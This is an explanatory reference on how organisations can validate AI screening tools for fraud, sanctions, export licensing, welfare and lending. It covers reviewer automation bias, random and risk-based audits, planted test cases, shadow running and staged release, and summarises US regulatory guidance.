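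Reviewers can't catch a violation that the model never refers to them. The recall of the whole process is the share of violations that the model flags, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers recognise. If the model flags 90% of violations and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the process catches 72%.

The share of flagged violations that reviewers recognise may depend on the number of alerts. System A in the earlier example flags 500 payments, while system B flags 2,160. At 100 minutes per alert, review would take about 830 hours for A and 3,600 for B. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the violations that A flags but, because they have to hurry, only 70% of those that B flags.

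| System | Missed by the model | Missed by reviewers | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 400 | 10,900 |
| B | 20 | 54 | 1,980 | 9,380 |

System B is still cheaper, but its advantage has shrunk from 6,420 to 1,520. If its reviewers recognised fewer than about 62% of the violations, A would be the better choice. An organisation can therefore choose the wrong model if it doesn't measure how well its reviewers perform under the expected workload.

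### How people respond to a model's advice

Seeing the model's answer may also change a reviewer's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A reviewer with this bias may follow incorrect advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Two experiments gave opposite results, although both involved the same three professional fraud analysts and real purchases from the same online merchant. In each, the analysts first reviewed purchases without the model's risk score, then others with it. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real proportion, about 15%, and let analysts escalate difficult cases.

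| Measure | 2021, without score | 2021, with score | 2022, without score | 2022, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 51% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Recall | 36% | 25% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 20% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Time per purchase | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Escalated | Not an option | Not an option | 5.9% | 2.2% |

In both experiments, analysts worked faster with the score. Their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and rose by nearly 6 in the second. There were only three analysts, and they always saw the score in the later stage, so practice or the particular purchases may explain part of either change. The fall in accuracy was only weakly significant (p = 0.08).

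The gain in the second experiment was worth less than it appears. Analysts wrongly blocked fewer legitimate purchases but caught almost the same share of fraud, and the merchant considers missed fraud the more costly error. When the researchers weighted each error by its cost, the share of revenue lost to wrong decisions fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that chance could explain. Approving every purchase would have been about 85% accurate, more than the analysts achieved with or without the score.

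Explanations of the score didn't help either. When Amarasinghe and colleagues showed analysts which facts had most influenced the model, the analysts became slower and more confident, but no better at the task. They did about as well with explanations built from randomly chosen facts.

A larger experiment shows which mistakes people are likely to notice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted errors in these figures. Participants corrected 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could catch only by understanding the rules for which emissions count.

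Participants also rejected correct answers. In one table, recognising that the suggested figure was correct required knowing the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The participants were online workers with brief training, so licensing officers would probably do better on rules they know. Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so the results don't show how many errors people would have made without them.

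People can also rely too little on advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with an AI system's grades, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system, but those with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

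Participants' scepticism did not protect applicants from bias either. The researchers had told participants whether their system took gender and nationality into account, but they were equally likely to follow its advice either way. Advice from the system that considered these traits shifted their choices against women and Italians.

Results vary just as widely elsewhere. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of a computer security team, analysts kept the AI assistant's verdict on 67% of alerts. They closed as harmless 26 of the 40 alerts that the assistant had labelled uncertain. These figures don't measure how often people were right to follow the advice.

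An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers will defer to a model or resist it, though it may be able to influence them. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. Incentives can discourage such questioning. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people acting as lenders overrode a model more often when its explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the model's predictions and avoided the explanations.

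Once reviewers have seen a model's answers, their decisions are also less useful for testing it. Suppose analysts working alone would disagree with a model on 10% of alerts, but adopt its answer in half of those cases when they can see it. Agreement with the model would rise from 90% to 95%, but if the model was wrong in half of the cases where analysts changed their answers, they would be no more accurate than before. Beck and colleagues similarly warn that when several reviewers see the same suggestions, their agreement with each other can overstate the quality of their work.

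### Does checking an answer take as much work as producing it?

IAPS argues that checking a language model's export classification takes as much effort as making one, so using a model with human review would save no labour. Its trial of Claude Opus 4.8 was qualitative and didn't measure this. Researchers gave the model example questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations, but no other support. The model identified an Nvidia Vera Rubin accelerator board from an image alone. It also recognised a controlled ASML lithography machine by name, although the researcher had mistyped the model number. In other answers, it converted units correctly and combined the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations.

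IAPS calls these results promising but preliminary, and the trial doesn't provide an error rate. By the rule of three, a model would have to answer about 300 varied questions, all correctly, to show that its error rate was below 1%. In a related task, classifying goods for US tariffs, *ATLAS* (2025) found that its specially adapted model got all ten digits of the code right only 40% of the time. Newer models may do much better, and tariff codes differ from export classifications, but the result shows why a few correct answers don't establish that a model is reliable.

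An organisation can measure whether checking a model's answers saves time compared with classifying every item by hand. Let t be the time needed to classify an item, v the time needed to check an answer, and a the model's accuracy. If an officer checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones, the average time per item is v + (1 − a)t, so the model saves time if v is less than a × t. If classification takes an hour, checking must take less than 57 minutes with a model that is 95% accurate, and less than 24 minutes with one that is 40% accurate.

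The time needed to check the model's answer also depends on what the answer is. If the model cites a control-list entry that covers machines above a certain precision, an officer can quickly compare that limit with the manufacturer's datasheet. If it answers that no entry applies, the officer may have to search the list from the beginning. IAPS's argument is therefore strongest for items that the model classifies as uncontrolled, where a mistake could let an export go ahead without a licence. It is weaker for answers that cite a specific entry, although the officer still has to consider whether a different entry fits better.

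The experiments give IAPS some support. The fraud analysts who saw a risk score saved between a quarter and a third of their time but still missed at least half of the fraud. Participants in Beck's experiment caught most copying errors but fewer than a third of errors in applying the rules, and classification depends mainly on applying rules. Officers who checked quickly might save time only by letting such errors through. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research consistent with this, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easier than doing the task alone.

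IAPS's standard, that a model must be at least as reliable as a licensing officer, also does not account for using a less reliable model to catch officers' mistakes.

Suppose an officer and a model each classify every item, both are right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 6% of items. If a second officer resolves those disagreements correctly, the error rate falls from 3% to no more than 0.1%. The second review adds slightly to the labour. The benefit shrinks if the first officer and the model tend to make the same mistakes. The first officer would also have to record an answer before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the procedures found to reduce over-reliance.

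## Tests that gather new evidence before and during deployment

Old records don't show how many violations the reviewers missed, or how refused applicants would have behaved if approved. To find out, an organisation has to investigate cases it would normally leave alone, create test cases with known answers, or try the tool on live cases. All of these take staff time, and some would be illegal in export control or sanctions screening.

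### Random audits of cleared cases

In a random audit, staff pick cleared cases at random and investigate each one as thoroughly as a suspicious case. Because any cleared case can be picked, the audit can find types of violation that both the reviewers and the model miss.

US Customs tested its targeting of travellers by also searching some at random. According to GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), inspectors randomly chose about 12,000 people a year at each large port for an intensive search, and compared the violations they found with those from targeted searches. For fiscal 2000, Customs estimated that it caught 15.3% of serious violations at land borders and 20.4% at airports. It rated targeted searches at airports as 15.6 times more effective than random ones, yet by these estimates inspectors still missed around four-fifths of serious violations. Customs could not have estimated the share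 it missed from records of targeted searches alone.

The estimates may be unreliable because the selection wasn't always random. One inspector told GAO that he always picked from the same line, although there were two. At the San Ysidro border crossing, the programme left out pedestrians and bus passengers, who made up about a third of international travellers there. An organisation can avoid this problem by having software draw the sample and counting how many of those cases staff fully investigated.

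Other border agencies check what their own screening lets through. Australian agencies choose which mail to screen partly from records of past seizures, most of which came from mail they had screened. *Screening International Mail*, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes a "leakage survey" meant to show what the unscreened mail contains. In New Zealand, officials re-checked more than 8,000 air passengers who had passed through airport controls. Scoop's *Passenger biosecurity keeping out high-risk goods* (2012) reports that 98.94% carried no medium- or high-risk goods, so about 85 people carried some.

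Finding rarer violations takes much larger audits. If 0.1% of cleared cases are violations, an audit of 3,000 cases will find three on average, with a 5% chance of finding none. If it finds exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.3%. At 100 minutes a case, the audit takes 5,000 hours. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 96,000 cases, as with checking calibration.

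An audit also misses whatever its investigators can't recognise. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns each year under its National Research Program. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), these audits implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year from 2014 to 2016. The IRS raises this to $278 billion to account for what auditors miss, which would mean they find only about half of the underreported tax. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why the adjustment is so large.

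The tax audits are expensive too. The IRS cut the annual sample from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to about 3,400 for 2016 because its resources were declining. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 didn't appear until October 2022, so a programme like this can't give early warning of a faulty tool.

Random audits are hardest to justify where the investigation itself harms people. Welfare investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so a random audit would impose this on people nobody suspects. A bank can usually reopen a dismissed sanctions alert without contacting the customer, so random audits of these alerts are much easier to justify.

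### Sampling by risk with known probabilities

Auditors can find more violations for the same effort by choosing risky cases more often. They can still estimate the total number of violations if every case has some chance of selection and they record that chance.

Suppose a bank has cleared 100,000 alerts, of which 100 are violations. A risk score separates 10,000 more suspicious alerts, with 80 of the violations, from the other 90,000, with 20. The bank audits 2,000 of the suspicious group (one in 5) and 1,000 of the rest (one in 90). On average it finds 16 violations in the suspicious group and 0.2 in the other, compared with three in a simple random audit of the same size. If pᵢ is the probability that the audit selected case i, the estimated total is:

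Σ 1/pᵢ, added up over the violations found

Each violation from the suspicious group counts as 5, and each one from the rest counts as 90. The average estimate is therefore 16 × 5 + 0.22 × 90, or about 100, which is correct.

This estimate is only somewhat more precise than one from a simple random audit, with a typical error of about 46 violations compared with 57. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 90,000 less suspicious alerts, where the audit usually finds nothing. By the rule of three, finding no violations in a sample of 1,000 of these alerts is still consistent with up to 270 violations among them. Sampling by risk is better for learning what kinds of violation a system misses than for estimating how many it misses.

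The bank should also not rely only on the tool's own score to decide which cases are risky. If the tool fails to recognize a type of front company, those cases will fall in the low-risk group, which auditors seldom examine. Using a different model or a list of warning signs from investigators to help select cases would make this less likely.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used IRS data to measure the trade-off between finding unpaid tax and estimating how much the average taxpayer underreported. The study used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to represent the whole population and tested several methods of choosing 600 returns a year to serve both goals.

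| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate | Random variation in the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Mostly highest amounts, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| By risk, with known probabilities | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

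Sampling by risk found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and its estimates had almost no bias but varied widely. Its typical error, counting both bias and variation, was about 31%, compared with about 10% for the method that audited the cases with the highest predictions plus some random ones and used a model to estimate the rest.

Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method for government use, because nobody can know the size of a bias in advance. An agency can also reduce random variation by averaging estimates over several years, but this may not reduce bias. An organisation that needs a single estimate quickly has more reason to consider the biased method.

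*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers follow a similar policy. They would investigate the most suspicious claims often and the least suspicious ones rarely, but every claim would have some chance of being investigated. The IRS now divides its research audits similarly. For 2021, it chose 1,500 returns from across the population and 2,500 that were likely to lead to large corrections.

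*Hidden Tails* instead chooses cases whose outcomes could most change the assessment of a model. If a model gives a borrower a 50% chance of default, its prediction is equally wrong whether or not the borrower repays, so the outcome barely changes the assessment. If it gives a 2% chance, the prediction is nearly right if the borrower repays and badly wrong if the borrower defaults. The method ranks cases by the difference in error between the two outcomes, multiplied by the uncertainty about the outcome and divided by the cost of finding it out.

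The paper tested the ranking on LendingClub loans with known repayment. It hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, then recovered about 16% of the hidden ones. The missing outcomes left a gap between the lowest and highest possible values of the model's largest errors. Choosing which cases to recover by the ranking narrowed this gap by a median of 61%, compared with 16% when choosing at random.

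That is a large saving, but the calculation assumed that the odds of default among hidden cases differed from those among similar known cases by a factor of at most three. The researchers had built this limit into the experiment, and a real lender wouldn't know it. The method also can't recover outcomes that never happened, such as repayment of a refused loan. It would suit dismissed sanctions alerts better, because a bank can reopen those.

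A model can have low ambiguity and still be poor. A program that gave every borrower a 50% chance of default would have no ambiguity, since its error would be the same whether or not the borrower defaulted. The ranking can also leave out some cases entirely, so an organisation that uses it should keep a small random audit as well.

### Approving a few refusals at random

A lender can approve a small, random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and track whether they repay. This detects wrongful refusals and supplies repayment records that the lender would otherwise lack. Monedo did this on a larger scale when it made 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants.

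Defaults among refused applicants are common enough that a lender can measure their rate with a modest sample. If 25% of these applicants would default, the lender can estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points by making 400 loans. With a profit of $100 on each repaid loan and a loss of $500 on each default, the lender would lose about $20,000 overall. Default also harms borrowers, so the lender should keep the loans small and exclude anyone it knows can't afford the payments.

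Automatically blocking suspect payments, too, prevents a payment firm from learning which ones were fraudulent, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out, but the firm can find out for some of them by letting a random share through.

Suppose it blocks 10,000 payments in a month, of which 6,000 look moderately suspicious and 4,000 highly suspicious. It releases 5% of the moderate group (300 payments) and 1% of the high group (40). If 90 of the 300 and 32 of the 40 prove fraudulent, the firm can estimate the number of frauds among all the payments it would have blocked:

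90 × 20 + 32 × 100 = 5,000

About half of the payments the system would have blocked were therefore legitimate, with a margin of error of about 600 payments. If the average purchase is $50 and errors cost what they did for the merchant Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, the month's test costs about $9,600.

The firm should limit the value of each released payment and the number released per card, or fraudsters could profit from repeated attempts. It should also absorb the losses, because releasing payments at random would be unacceptable if cardholders had to pay for the fraud. The firm should not randomly release payments that might go to a sanctioned party.

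### Blind re-review

An organisation can use blind re-review to check whether its tool or its past reviewers were right when they disagreed. A panel receives the original files without either answer, and each member decides alone before they compare results. If the panel reviews 200 disagreements and sides with the tool in 120, the tool's share is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%, so the tool was probably right more often than the past reviewers. With three panel members each spending 100 minutes per file, the review would take 1,000 hours of work.

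A repeated review can miss errors that the panel shares with the original reviewers, so it helps to choose panelists whose expertise differs from theirs. When two groups of IRS examiners independently reviewed returns from people with incomes above $30 million, they generally identified different problems, according to GAO.

Re-reviewing closed files harms nobody if the panel is cleared to see them. But a panel's agreement is not acceptable as the only evidence that a tool misses few violations.

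### Planted cases and cases written from a new rule

A planted case is an invented application or customer record that testers slip into the live queue. Because they know the right answer, they can measure recall directly, counting as misses any violations that the tool flags but a hurried reviewer releases. Catching all 300 of 300 planted violations would show a miss rate below 1%, but only for the kinds of violation the testers thought to invent.

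A realistic planted test case takes work to create, since an invented buyer needs documents and perhaps a website. Someone must also stop the case before it leads to an issued licence or a freeze on a real person's account. An exporter could break the law by sending a false application to a licensing office, so the office has to run this test itself.

When a rule changes, testers can write cases from its text before anyone has made a decision under it. For the January 2026 chip rule, they could describe two exports that differ only in the chips' total processing performance, with 20,900 in one and 21,100 in the other, so that they fall on either side of the limit for case-by-case review. Another pair could differ only in whether the chips ship from the United States.

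Testing ten conditions with two cases each, and wording each case five ways, gives 100 tests. These cover only 20 different situations, but they would quickly reveal a tool that still applied the old rule. Two officers should write the answers independently, because even a careful answer key can be wrong, as Huyut found with the 21 incorrect birth dates.

Testers should expect a tool to apply every explicit condition correctly. They can't specify a single correct outcome for applications that officials will weigh case by case, so for these the test should check whether the tool refers the case and the relevant facts to a person. Testers must not treat success on these written cases as evidence that the tool can detect a lying buyer.

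### Substitutes for random approval in export control and sanctions

A licensing office can't test its screening by approving suspected weapons shipments at random, and a bank can't do so by releasing payments to suspected sanctions targets. Both can instead look for wrongful refusals through blind re-review, and for misses by planting test cases and checking real cases they cleared.

For export licences, new evidence can come from visits after shipment. Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security used 300 of its yearly checks (1,786 in fiscal 2025) on randomly chosen licensed shipments. If 3% of such shipments were diverted and inspectors could recognise the diversions, the Bureau would expect to find nine. If inspectors found none, the rate of diversions they could recognise would probably be below 1%. The Bureau should separately report visits refused by a buyer or foreign government,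 because counting them as passes would hide the most worrying cases.

These visits would use about a sixth of the Bureau's scarce post-shipment checks, leaving fewer for suspicious buyers.

Testers can also use later enforcement findings to check whether a tool would have flagged the original applications of companies that the authorities eventually caught. They must remove everything that became known after those applications, including news stories and later additions to a sanctions list. This test costs little, but it is slow and covers only violators who were caught.

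A bank can reopen a random sample of dismissed sanctions alerts and investigate them fully without releasing a payment. If the bank finds a true match, it has to act, so it should have lawyers and investigators ready before the audit begins.

### Shadow running and Amsterdam's welfare pilot

In shadow running, the tool processes live cases but nobody uses its output. This can reveal missing data, unfamiliar types of case, or more alerts than staff could handle. Because people still decide without the tool, shadow running doesn't reveal what happens to applicants they refuse, or how reviewers would respond to the tool's advice.

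Shadow running takes few resources, but a bank can't ignore a warning that a customer is on a sanctions list just because the tool is on trial. A separate team should see the most serious warnings after the reviewer has decided but before the bank sends the payment.

Amsterdam tried something close to this with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city built it from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that investigators then re-examined applications from 2021 and 2022 that the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. After adjusting the model to reduce bias, the city used it on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023.

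| | Earlier tests | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with caseworkers | 20% improvement in accuracy | No better at identifying applications that deserved investigation |
| Number of investigations | The city expected fewer | More |
| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch applicants and men at first; about equal by Dutch nationality after the adjustment | Dutch applicants and women |

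The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports the gain in accuracy and the city's estimate that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

The model probably prompted too many investigations because its threshold was too low. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this difference led to the low threshold, and that the city could easily have fixed it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

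The pilot was also small. If the model had flagged 7% of applications, investigators would have had about 110 cases, and their estimate of the share that deserved investigation would have had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The model flagged more than 7%, so the actual margin was probably narrower. The result is good evidence against a large improvement over caseworkers, but it does not rule out a small one.

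Accounts of the pilot also disagree about what the city compared the model with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the usual screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications, and the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes an enforcement employee checking the model's labels. If caseworkers didn't independently screen the same applications, a change in who applied could explain part of the difference.

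### The present process as the comparator

Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, a step organisations often skip. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to the caseworkers' process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why we should hold AI systems to a higher standard than people.

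An organisation that rejects a tool keeps its present process and that process's errors. If it requires 99% accuracy, it could reject a tool that gets 97% of cases right and keep reviewers who get 93% right. It could also accept a tool that does worse than an unusually good team. A fairer test compares the process with and without the tool on the same cases, weighting errors the same way in both.

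This comparison can also require far fewer investigations than measuring either process alone. The organisation needs to investigate only the cases on which the two processes disagree, because cases that both treat alike don't affect the difference between them, as with the refused applicants whom both scorecards accepted.

Suppose the tool and the human reviewers disagree on 300 of 10,000 cases. Investigators examine those 300 and find 12 violations that only the reviewers flagged and 30 that only the tool flagged. The tool therefore missed 18 fewer violations than the reviewers did, and investigators can establish this without examining the other 9,700 cases. The organisation still needs a random audit to find out how many violations both missed.

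A tool that improves on the present process may still leave an unacceptable risk, for example if officers miss half of all dangerous exports and the tool misses 45%. A single tool also makes the same mistake every time, so a smuggler who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it, whereas different officers might have caught some of the attempts. An organisation should therefore set maximum miss rates for the most dangerous kinds of case, as well as comparing the tool with the present process.

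### Reviewers with and without the tool

A shadow test compares the tool with reviewers, but most organisations intend reviewers to use the tool. To measure how the tool affects reviewers' work, organisations can randomly assign cases to reviewers who see its advice or to reviewers who don't. This detects automation bias, ignored warnings and time savings that come from careless checking.

Suppose reviewers miss 30% of violations without the tool and the organisation hopes to reduce that to 20%. A trial comparing reviewers with and without the tool needs about 290 violations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If 2% of ordinary cases are violations, each group needs about 14,500 cases, and the true status of every case must be known. Planting violations among the cases makes the trial much smaller.

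Each reviewer should work both with and without the tool, in random order. If reviewers were instead split into two groups, a few unusually good reviewers in one group could decide the result. Random order matters because if everyone used the tool last, practice could explain the improvement. The two fraud experiments with the same three analysts had that weakness. Continuing the trial becomes unacceptable once there is strong evidence that one group is making many more dangerous errors.

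### Staged release and a stopping rule

A staged release limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. The organisation starts with a small share of low-risk cases, audits the results and expands the tool's use only if it stays within limits set in advance.

For example, an organization might audit 1,000 cleared cases at each stage and stop if it finds four or more violations. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, it has a 2% chance of stopping unnecessarily at any one stage. If the rate is 0.5%, it has a 73% chance of stopping, and at 1% it will almost certainly stop. A stricter rule would catch more bad tools but also stop more good ones. Managers should choose the rule before they see any results, because they will find it harder to be strict once they have spent money on the tool.

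Tests also need limits that a good tool can pass. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases it takes to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, a test of 179 cases has an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10%. If the organisation wants the same guarantee for each of 50 types of case at once, it needs 450 cases of each type. If the true rate is 9%, it needs 13,407 of each, because that rate is so close to the limit.

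The IRS began testing an AI method for choosing its research audits on returns for 2019, then stopped using the old method for later years before it had fully evaluated the new one. GAO found that the IRS had set no performance targets for deciding whether the change had worked.

A staged release is unacceptable where even one error could be catastrophic, unless a person still checks every case. A staged release also needs a fallback, so the organisation must keep enough trained reviewers to resume screening by hand.

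### A validation plan for an export licensing tool

Suppose a licensing office handles 30,500 applications a year, about as many as the Bureau processed in 2025, and half are routine repeat orders. The office wants a tool that reads each application and recommends either approval or referral to an officer. The tool can't refuse an application, so officers remain responsible for every refusal. Before testing begins, the office freezes the tool's version and writes down these requirements.

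| Step | Cases | Requirement for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Cases written from the current rules | 200, in pairs on either side of each condition | The tool applies every explicit condition correctly |
| Shadow running | Three months, about 7,600 applications | The tool can read live files, and officers can handle the number of referrals |
| Blind re-review of disagreements | About 380, if the tool and officers disagree on 5% | The tool alone would approve no more bad applications than officers alone did |
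| Randomised comparison | 600 planted violations over six months, half reviewed with the tool | Officers miss no more violations with the tool, within the trial's margin of error |
| Staged release | Repeat orders only: 20% for four months, 50% for four months, then all | Fewer than four bad approvals in an audit of 1,000 at each stage |
| Checks during use | 300 random post-shipment visits a year | The office investigates every diversion and suspends the tool for similar cases |

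If officers miss 30% of the planted violations both with and without the tool, the trial can usually rule out an increase in the miss rate of more than about 9 percentage points. An increase of that size may be too large for goods with military uses, so the office would keep those goods out of the staged release or plant more cases involving them.

The audits during the staged release rely on application files, so a buyer with convincing false documents could pass them. The visits after shipment are meant to catch some of those buyers. Before a rule change takes effect, the office writes new test cases, and it sends all affected applications to officers until the tool passes those tests.

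If each review takes 100 minutes, each planted application five hours and each case written from the rules two hours, the plan would take about 10,300 hours, not counting the visits. That is about a fifth of the time the office would spend reviewing a year's applications. A smaller office could save time by testing the tool on only one type of goods and using it only for those goods.

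## What regulators require of validation

US bank regulators, the White House budget office, the European Union and New York State all have rules or guidance on testing screening systems. Most expect more than a high agreement rate. But some of the guidance is voluntary, and the binding rules don't apply to many of the systems this reference covers.

### US banking guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced their main guidance on testing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes the 2011 guidance SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according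 to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes", so a bank that followed it would not rely on an agreement rate. For a scorecard, the bank would check whether borrowers repaid, not whether loan officers would have approved them. One form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, in which the bank runs the model on past data and compares its predictions with what happened. The agencies also mention out-of-time tests and describe monitoring a model in use for changes in clients, products and markets.

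They add that if a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgment. A model trained on analysts' decisions relies on expert judgment in much the same way, so a bank using such a model would have reason to test the analysts too.

SR 26-2 is less useful where outcomes are missing. It lets a bank's approach depend on the available data but doesn't explain what to do about refused applicants or dismissed alerts. A lender could back-test a new scorecard on approved loans, as the guidance suggests, and still badly underestimate defaults. The guidance also doesn't discuss how many known violations a test needs, or how to adjust the results for a realistic base rate.

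Banks that buy a model should validate it too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. They should learn what data the vendor used and monitor the model's results themselves. SymphonyAI's figure of 98% agreement at one institution would therefore not be enough to validate the model at another bank.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no enforceable standards. A bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so, though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. A bank that tested only for agreement would therefore risk regulatory action mainly after a problem had occurred.

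The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even those banks may use a model before they finish validating it if the business need is urgent, though the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

### Language models and AI agents in banks

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which can act on its own. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". They also exclude fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

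These exclusions could leave much of sanctions screening outside the guidance. If a bank uses fixed rules to match customers' names with a sanctions list, then has a language model review the alerts, neither step would clearly count as a model under SR 26-2, although an ordinary credit scorecard would. The 2021 statement, which the agencies withdrew, addressed anti-money-laundering systems specifically, but it was not strict either. Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules* quotes the agencies acknowledging that not all banks used such models or had a formal framework for managing them.

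Supervisors did pay attention to the newer systems. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

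In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, including its use in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. It suggests that a bank match its controls to the harm an error could do rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

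The framework also addresses rare violations, at least in general terms. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that monitoring may cover average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm. An examiner applying this to a sanctions tool would want to know how many listed people it clears, whatever its overall accuracy. But the law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. A bank could therefore report only an agreement rate without breaking any rule in the framework.

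### Federal agencies' own systems

An export licensing tool at the Bureau of Industry and Security would instead come under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as more flexible than the Biden administration memorandum it replaced, and as leaving more to individual agencies.

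The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the agency's existing process. If the agency can't see a vendor's code or data, it still has to test the product, for example by submitting queries and observing the answers.

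An agreement rate alone would not meet these requirements, because a tool can match past licensing decisions without preventing any diversion of goods. But the memorandum does not prescribe a method for finding out real-world outcomes, so an agency could accept fairly weak evidence. OMB's advice on buying AI tells agencies to make sure that vendors haven't trained a system on the test data, because such a system could appear accurate in tests but perform worse in use.

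Each agency's chief AI officer must set up ways to monitor high-impact systems after deployment. Agencies had a year to document that they were meeting the minimum requirements, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

These requirements have several exceptions. For example, a pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. Some exemption makes sense because agencies need pilots to gather evidence. But the conditions don't cap the number of cases or months, and letting people opt out can distort the results. If exporters with something to hide opted out of a licensing pilot, the tool would miss fewer violations in the pilot than in general use.

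The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

An agency may also conclude that its system isn't high-impact. A system can be high-impact with or without human review. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the government's personnel office told agencies in August that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category requiring more scrutiny. The Bureau could make a similar argument about a tool that only advises licensing officers.

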